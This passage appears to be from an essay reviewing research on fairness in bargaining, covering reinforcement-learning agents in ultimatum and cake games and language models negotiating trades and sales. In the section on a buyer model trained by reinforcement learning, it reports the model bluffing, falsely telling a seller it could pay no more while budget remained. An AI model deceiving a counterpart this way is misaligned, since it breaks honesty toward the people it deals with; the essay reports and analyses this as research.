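The responder can hold out longer against a low offer, while the proposer can hold out longer against a demand for 0.8. The Nash bargaining solution also favors the equal split, where the product of the two payoffs is 0.25, compared with 0.21 at an offer of 0.3 and 0.16 at a demand for 0.8. Failed deals lower the values in the learners' tables in much the same proportions, although the learners don't calculate any of this. The responder's advantage shrinks as the low offer approaches half, which fits the weaker fairness that Zheng and colleagues found there.

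If this explanation is right, diminishing returns would make these agents less fair. A responder whose utility was the square root of its money could tolerate only two failed rounds to move from 0.3 to half, one fewer than a proposer with ordinary money payoffs. Diminishing returns would have given the agents a reason to insure before they knew their roles, but once bargaining starts, they make the poorer side give in sooner. Running the experiment with such payoffs would show which effect matters more.

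Zheng and colleagues also ran the game with random roles and with permanently fixed ones, and got similar results. Even a responder that would never be the proposer usually got half. So neither role swapping nor uncertainty about which role a player will have produces the fairness in this model. In André and Baumard's model, a responder with no chance of proposing gets nothing, because it can only leave for another partner. In Zheng and colleagues' model, it faces the same proposer again, and the proposer can learn from its refusals to offer more.

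The small menu of offers may make the learners look fairer than they are. Half was the only option between a low offer and an overgenerous one, so the experiment can't show whether the learners would have settled on 0.42 or 0.47 if those offers had been available.

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a different model in which players on a grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and demands. These players were also fairer when they valued past experience and future rewards. They were fairer than players that copied successful neighbours, as players do in the earlier evolutionary models. But the review acknowledges that behavioural experiments have provided little direct evidence that people decide by reinforcement learning, and that other models of learning may fit the same behaviour.

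### What the proposer can see

In September 2026, some of the same researchers added a reward for equality in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026). They kept the roles fixed and gave each player one value table for money and another for fairness. Players earned the fairness reward whenever they both received the same amount. A weight ω set how much the fairness table counted in each player's decisions.

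With no weight on fairness, about 85% of offers and demands were for half. As the weight or the reward increased, proposers came to offer half almost all the time. Responders became more willing to accept 0.3 at a moderate weight, but mostly demanded half again at a higher weight. Zhang and colleagues call the responders at the moderate weight "forgiving". Proposers were usually offering half, so a low demand barely reduced the responders' payoffs, and it saved the deal when a proposer picked 0.3 at random.

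At the highest weights, responders chose each of the three demands, including 0.8, about equally often. A failed deal earned the full fairness reward because two players who both get nothing have equal payoffs, so an agent rewarded only for equality has no reason to prefer an even split to no deal.

In another version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the proposer see only its own last offer, whereas before it had also seen what the responder demanded. When neither player had a fairness reward, this change eliminated fair play, and both settled on 0.3. Fairness among purely selfish learners therefore depended on proposers knowing what responders would accept, as it did in the evolutionary model by Nowak and colleagues. Real proposers often don't have this information, because someone who accepts half doesn't reveal whether they would have taken less.

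### Giving agents other concerns

Researchers had begun adding social concerns to learning agents before these experiments. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike being behind others and, separately, dislike being ahead. For N agents, an agent's reward becomes

own payoff − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which it is ahead),

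where the averages are over the other N − 1 agents. They loosely call the two dislikes envy and guilt.

In one of their games, five agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Ordinary selfish learners did badly. When all five agents had guilt, two of them cleaned the river consistently and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help. In a second game, agents could permanently exhaust the apples by picking too fast, and one envious agent out of five was enough to protect the supply by fining the others. Each fine reduced the envious agent's reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50, so the group lost much of what it gained by preserving the apples.

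The guilt worked partly because it came quickly. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared. Selfish agents have trouble connecting what they do now with a shortage much later, and with an immediate penalty for being ahead, they don't need to. This suggests that a sense of fairness can help even agents whose long-term interests already favour cooperation, if they are poor at foreseeing those interests. But guilty agents are easy to exploit, and the programmer gave these agents their guilt. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce it in learning agents.

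In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to train agents to cooperate even when they would be selfish at test time. During training, agents shared random proportions of their rewards with one another, and each had only unreliable information about how much anyone was sharing. An agent couldn't be sure whether another shared its interests, so it had to watch what the other did. Baker then tested the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no sharing and no uncertainty.

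Agents that were selfish throughout training always defected. Those trained with uncertain sharing cooperated with each other and defected more against an opponent that always defected. The uncertainty mattered, since reciprocity never appeared when agents knew that they shared their rewards equally.

This training is somewhat like a veil of ignorance, because agents learn one policy for many possible relationships before they find out which one they are in. But they are uncertain about whom they have reason to care for, not about whether they will be rich or poor, and this uncertainty led to reciprocity rather than fairness. In a survival game with enough food for two agents out of three, pairs tended to form and drive the third away, and up to 90% of deaths fell on one agent. Deaths fell more evenly among selfishly trained agents, although more of them died. An insurance pact can likewise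 protect its members well while leaving someone else out.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) examines how reputation affects learners in a population divided into a majority and a minority. One agent at a time could sacrifice some payoff to give another a larger benefit, and observers then judged the first agent good or bad. Their judgement could depend on what that agent did, on the recipient's reputation and on whether the two belonged to the same group.

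Smit and Santos first worked out which norms for judging behavior could sustain cooperation, then checked whether Q-learners would learn to cooperate under them. The learners achieved fair cooperation under only some of these norms. When helping brought only small benefits, some agents had to be cooperative from the start. If the majority group refused to help, the minority group couldn't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that refused didn't have this effect on the majority.

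### Fair in different ways

Two cooperative agents can still fail to cooperate with each other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two people want to go to a concert together and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
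|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum of the payoffs chooses Bach, as would a chooser behind Harsanyi's veil, whose average payoff there is 2.5. An agent trained to maximise the smaller payoff chooses Stravinsky, as Rawls's parties would. Under the Nash bargain, the coin toss is best. A respectable principle supports each option, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get nothing in every round.

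Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately and then put them together, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the concert problem, agents that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse. In a more complex game, some agents mistook the other's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

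As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tried giving agents several acceptable principles. An agent that noticed its partner following a different principle would choose again from its list, and would punish only real cheating. This worked well as long as the two lists overlapped. However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's principle, so each company has an incentive to build a stubborn agent. They think the trade-off between avoiding breakdowns and avoiding exploitation is fundamental. Two updateless agents bargaining with each other face a similar problem.

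Asking both companies to train behind a veil wouldn't remove the disagreement by itself. They would also have to agree on how cautious the imagined chooser should be and how to compare the two players' payoffs. These choices matter much less in symmetrical games, because every impartial principle leads to the same fair coin toss.

### Fairness by design

Some programmers specify the principle directly. The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, by Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), live in groups of four and gather berries, which they can eat or throw to others. Each agent gains 0.4 if its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't. Agents in a comparison condition get no such reward, but all agents get 0.5 for throwing a berry to someone.

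In one set-up, each agent could pick only from its own plot, and some plots grew more berries than others.

| Average result | Comparison group | Agents with the maximin reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini coefficient) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |

The agents with the maximin reward more often learned rules such as throwing a berry when their own health was high and a neighbour was doing badly. This looks like a need-based transfer among herders, except that an agent with a rich plot helps because the programmer rewards it for helping, whether or not it could ever need help itself. The results therefore show that a Rawlsian reward can benefit a group, including its poorest members, but not that self-interested agents would adopt one. Woodgate and colleagues in fact want their agents to follow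 a principle that doesn't depend on how others already behave.

Adding a few agents with fixed behaviour may also make a population fairer. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never change roles. Proposers offer half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept anything. The simulated humans tend to copy those in their own role who do better, while the AI agents' behaviour stays fixed.

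AI receivers that insisted on half were more effective than AI proposers that always offered it. Generous proposers give receivers no reason to become stricter, since even a receiver who would accept a tenth gets half from them. When people almost always copied whoever was more successful, it took at least 58 strict AI receivers to make both groups fair, and generous AI proposers had no effect on their own. But generous proposers could replace some of the strict receivers, so 20 receivers and 38 proposers were also enough.

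About eight AI proposers were enough under the same conditions if they offered half only to receivers who would refuse anything less. Receivers who would accept less get lower offers from these agents, as they do because of reputation in the model by Nowak and colleagues. A selfish proposer that knew every receiver's minimum would make the same offers. Song and colleagues assume that the AI has this knowledge and never makes a mistake. A real system that misjudged people would sometimes offer a tenth to someone who insisted on half, and both would get nothing.

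## Bargaining by language models, before and after training

The learners in those simulations start with no information about how people divide things, so any fairness they show must come from their payoffs or from the programmer. A large language model, by contrast, learns many human customs during *pretraining*, when developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. That writing is full of people haggling, splitting bills and complaining that somebody cheated them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and they may also reward it for the bargains it strikes.

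When a model offers half, it may be copying a custom, or it may have learned that offering half is rewarded. An experimenter can tell which by changing the payoffs. A model that is copying a custom should still offer half in games where doing so earns it nothing, while one that learned from payoffs should change its offer.

### How models split money

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games. The models played competitive and coordination games similarly, but their cooperation rates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

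Models differed less when they had to divide something. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In a demand game like Skyrms's cake game, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41%. Two players with such demands would leave between 18% and 36% of the cake unclaimed, so these models are modest rather than fair in Skyrms's terms.

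An even offer from a language model, like one from a person, may reflect only fear of refusal. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned attitudes to both players of an ultimatum game. A "greedy" Claude Opus 4.8 still proposed an even split when the responder was fair or greedy, but kept 89% to 90% of the money when the responder was selfless. Fear of refusal would produce this pattern if the proposer could tell what kind of responder it faced.

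The last round of a repeated game is a cleaner test, because a player who defects there has no future help to lose. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten but never in round ten, as a selfish player who understood the game well might. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, well above the 10% to 20% typical of people. The game does not reward this cooperation, which may be a habit from human text, a disposition that the developer trained into the model, or, as Affonso allows, a failure to apply backward reasoning to cooperation.

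### Fair trades and generous ones

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing swaps, and each keeps whatever value they gain. The study used 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and programs called *Bayesian agents*. These programs estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected profit. Each game had only one kind of player.

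| Kind of player | Typical proposal | Share of the possible gains realised, three colours |
|---|---|---|
| People | About one chip for one | 59% |
| GPT-4o | More chips offered than requested | 62% |
| Bayesian agents | More chips requested than offered | Between 74% and 80% |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well. People traded equal numbers of chips, even though they were anonymous and had little reason to protect a reputation. GPT-4o often gave away several chips for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have cost it money. Other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers.

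Trading one chip for one doesn't divide the gain equally. If a blue chip is worth 45 cents to Adam and 90 to Eve, and a green chip is worth 50 to each, then swapping Adam's blue chip for Eve's green one gains him 5 cents and her 40. They can't equalise their gains because neither knows the other's values, but they can both count chips. One-for-one trading therefore supports Sugden's view of fairness as a convention that is easy to learn and apply. It is only weak evidence against Binmore, because people who can't observe need or benefit have little else to base a trade on.

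In Qian's game, the models could not see what the others wanted either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and colour. In some runs, the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The seller's written reasoning showed that it identified those priorities early, yet the seller did worse, and the buyer better, than when neither side had such a list. The seller conceded what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return.

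In Binmore's terms, the sellers in this experiment were capable of empathy but behaved rather as if they felt sympathy, adopting the buyer's preferences as their own. This is not evidence of a fairness norm, because a fair bargainer would also have looked after her own interests, and because the final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what either party valued.

### Dividing goods between other people

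A model with nothing at stake is in the position of an impartial judge. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among people and compared the answers with those of human subjects in an earlier experiment. In their example, one recipient values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25.

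| Division | First recipient's utility | Second recipient's utility | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good to the first, first good to the second, one discarded | 35 | 35 | Equal utilities |
| First good to the first, the rest to the second | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| First and third goods to the first, second good to the second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

In problems of this kind, people often choose equal utilities, even when that lowers the total. The models rarely did. They more often produced divisions in which nobody would prefer another person's bundle, and when the instructions didn't ask for fairness, they maximised the total. But when Hosseini and Khanna offered several finished divisions and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the one with equal utilities. These two models apparently found it easier to recognise a fair division than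 to work one out, as one would expect if they had learned the idea of equality from text but were poor at the arithmetic. Later models are much better at arithmetic, so the gap may have closed.

When the researchers also made the judge one of the recipients, the answers of all four models changed, but the human subjects' answers did not change significantly. A veil of ignorance is supposed to prevent a judge's own stake from affecting the answer. The human result is a little surprising, since the judgements people of different ages made about ventilators did reflect their own interests, but the subjects here were dividing goods on a questionnaire and had much less at stake.

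### What pretraining can explain

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested models in a one-shot ultimatum game and an open-ended Nash bargaining game in *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025). Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, reports that they showed fairness in such bargaining emerges from pretraining but is not guaranteed. This is plausible, because human writing is the obvious source of ideas about splitting money for a model that has never been rewarded for a deal.

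Pretraining can't explain everything. Developers presumably pretrain on broadly similar text, yet Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Size accounts for part of OpenAI's drop, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, differences this large probably come from the training that follows pretraining.

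Bargaining demands varied much less. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands stayed between 32% and 51% and were unrelated to how often they cooperated. One possible explanation is that pretraining gives all models a similar sense of a reasonable share, while later training determines how far they will trust or forgive a partner. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would test this directly. It would also help to know whether stronger models are settling on one way of bargaining. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which tested leading models in three negotiation games, challenges the idea that better general reasoning leads models to converge on rational strategies.

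### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

If norms of sharing approximate insurance, people should contribute more when the danger is greater. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players each have 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

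Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the risk, p. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone pays an equal share, and can expect to keep (1 − p) × 40 units if nobody pays. That expected amount is 4 units at a risk of 90% and 28 at a risk of 30%. Players who average over outcomes would therefore agree in advance to pay if the risk is above 50% and not to pay if it is below.

Huynh and colleagues ran the game with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20. Four of the five paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, which lost them money for no benefit. Replacing moral language in the instructions with neutral wording made no difference. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

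Several of the models understood the game. When asked separately, they correctly identified which strategy paid better at each level of risk, but they went on contributing as before. Human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high. This is the strongest evidence that a model can copy the form of a sharing norm without the reasons for it. People do split equally, but they also adjust to the stakes, which the models mostly did not do here.

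Unlike in the foragers' pact, the catastrophe in this game strikes all six players together, so they share a cost rather than insure one another against individual bad luck. A version in which one randomly chosen player lost everything each round would be closer to insurance.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. Within a single group, whoever contributes least always earns the most, because everyone in the group faces the same catastrophe. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured the smallest contributor, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups of six, copying favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. As in Schank's simulations, an agent that contributes little can earn more than the rest of its group even when the group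 does badly.

### A buyer rewarded for its own gain

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on the results of its bargains. The model was a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. It acted as the buyer and haggled over 802 products with a seller that was a copy of the original model and was not trained. Each side knew only its own price limit, and software stopped the seller from selling below cost.

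If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward for a deal was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When a deal can benefit both sides, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. For example, if the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $40 earns 0.5 and a price of $32 earns 0.9. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal earns a negative reward. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

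Training ran for 60 rounds of updates, which the researchers divide into four phases.

1. In rounds 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Before training, it had opened close to its full budget.
2. In rounds 12 to 20, its offers became so low that the seller often walked away, and the buyer's average reward stopped rising.
3. In rounds 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in a deal.
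4. In rounds 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but it now argued for longer and kept the seller talking, so about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it offered its full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller that it could go no higher. The seller accepted. This claim was false, since the buyer had another $26 to spend, but the reward did not discourage bluffing.

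The table below shows the results for 128 products outside the training set. The last two rows multiply the shares by the deal rate, so a failed negotiation counts as zero gain.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the surplus when they agree | 24% | 84% |
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 73% | 92% |
| Buyer's average gain, as a share of the possible surplus | 18% | 77% |
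| Seller's average gain, as a share of the possible surplus | 56% | 15% |

The division was already unfair before training, when the buyer gave the seller three-quarters of the surplus. After training, the buyer took most of it, but the two sides together gained more because fewer deals failed. A person with an even chance of being buyer or seller, who valued every dollar equally, would therefore prefer the trained buyer, since the average share is 46% rather than 37%. A maximin chooser would prefer the untrained buyer by a small margin, because the worse-off side gets 18% rather than 15%.

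Liu and colleagues also instructed the seller to behave in different ways. The figures are average rewards.

| Seller's manner | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Both buyers gave only slightly better terms to a seller who pleaded desperation than to a neutral one, but far better terms to a seller who refused to compromise. The Maasai custom of *osotua*, by contrast, rewards need rather than toughness. However, the sellers were only pretending to be in need, and the buyers lost nothing by ignoring it.

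The trained buyer also did well against a stronger seller that it had not faced in training. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed 75% of deals and earned an average reward of 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% but averaged 0.18.

### Learners that play the other side

In Liu's study, the learner always plays the buyer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, randomly assigned the learner to be the buyer or the seller in each negotiation. They first trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Then they had the models negotiate against GPT-4.1, which did not learn, and rewarded them for their own share of the surplus and for following the rules of the game.

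Imitation roughly doubled the learners' shares, and training on rewards then undid the gain. When the smaller model was buying from GPT-4.1, for example, its share rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after training on rewards. Over the same stages, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%, then rose to 99%.

The same kind of self-interest can explain both this result and that of Liu and colleagues, though the two look like opposites. After imitation, the larger model lost half its sales by holding out for good prices. Even if it took 75% of the surplus whenever it made a sale, it would have averaged 37% over all its negotiations. After reward training, it took 40% of the surplus in 99% of its negotiations, a slightly higher average. Bergemann and colleagues also blame their reward, because the part based on the learner's share is zero whether it sensibly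 walks away or accepts a losing deal. Liu's buyer, by contrast, could lose points for a bad deal, and it faced a weaker opponent.

Rewarding a model for its own gain makes it adapt to its opponent, but doesn't reliably make it greedy or generous. Playing both roles didn't make it fair either, because the way the learner treats GPT-4.1 when selling doesn't affect how GPT-4.1 treats it when the learner buys. The foragers also swap positions, but each has to keep dealing with a partner who remembers how they were treated.

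Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament in which five untrained models played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves. The instructions recommended aggressive opening offers, so the results are weak evidence of the models' ordinary sense of fairness. DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with its copy, with 51.5% going to the seller. When OpenAI's o3, the most successful bargainer in the tournament, played its copy, the seller got 67.7%, because the seller names a price first and o3 made the most of that advantage. A copy of o3 that didn't yet know its role would have no reason to object, since with an even chance of each role it could expect half the surplus from a completed deal, whatever the price.

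In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later trained a seller instead of a buyer. The seller has one product and several possible buyers, talks to each privately, and can send only a limited number of messages. The trained seller learned to probe for the buyer with the largest budget, and it gained substantially more than leading untrained models. In André and Baumard's model, the chance to leave for another partner protects the weaker side. Here only the seller has other partners, and a buyer can't find out what anyone else has offered, so the arrangement helps the side that is already strong.

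### What the training leaves out

These three experiments supply few of the conditions that produced fair division in the earlier models.

| Condition | Trained buyer | Buyer or seller at random | Trained seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner plays both roles | No | Yes | No |
| The other side learns too | No | No | No |
| The same partners meet again | No | No | No |
| A party can turn to someone else | No | No | Only the seller |

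The fixed opponent may matter most. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the responder's refusals taught the proposer to offer more. An opponent that can't learn has no use for such refusals. Its weaknesses stay the same throughout training, and the learner finds them. The resulting division isn't an equilibrium, since the seller would presumably do better if it could bargain differently. By Binmore's standard, then, an 84% share for the buyer isn't a norm, and we can infer little from it about what two adapting models would settle on.

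Human partners might provide the missing resistance to low offers. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples totalling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how others would judge various ways of dividing money. They found that people think it more acceptable to reject an offer when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when the person made it. If people act on these judgements, low offers would be less profitable for a model that learned from bargaining with them than they were for Liu's buyer.

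Older work on simpler negotiating programs suggests that training conditions can determine whether they bargain fairly. Singh reports that when Lewis and colleagues rewarded a dialogue program for its own points in 2017, it stopped bargaining even-handedly. But in 2023, Chawla and colleagues recovered nearly equal outcomes by changing how they arranged the selfish training. In February 2026, Zhang, Xu and Dou found that learning agents came to split evenly under market rules that favoured even splits. Singh concludes that training alone can't reliably produce fair results, and that a negotiation system should enforce them directly.

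The three language-model experiments also have no equivalent of a hungry day. Rewards rise in proportion to the surplus, so the learner has no insurance motive to share. A closer test of the insurance account would have two models meet repeatedly, with the stronger position assigned by luck each time, and would penalise a run of bad outcomes more than it rewarded a run of good ones. If the account is right, the models should share more as luck becomes more variable, and less when either can store its gains.

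An ordinary pretrained model would be a poor subject for that experiment because it might share equally by default from the first round, as most of the models did in the collective-risk game. Liu's trained buyer would be a better subject because it no longer tends to make concessions. If it began to share with a partner it met repeatedly, the new conditions would be the most likely cause.
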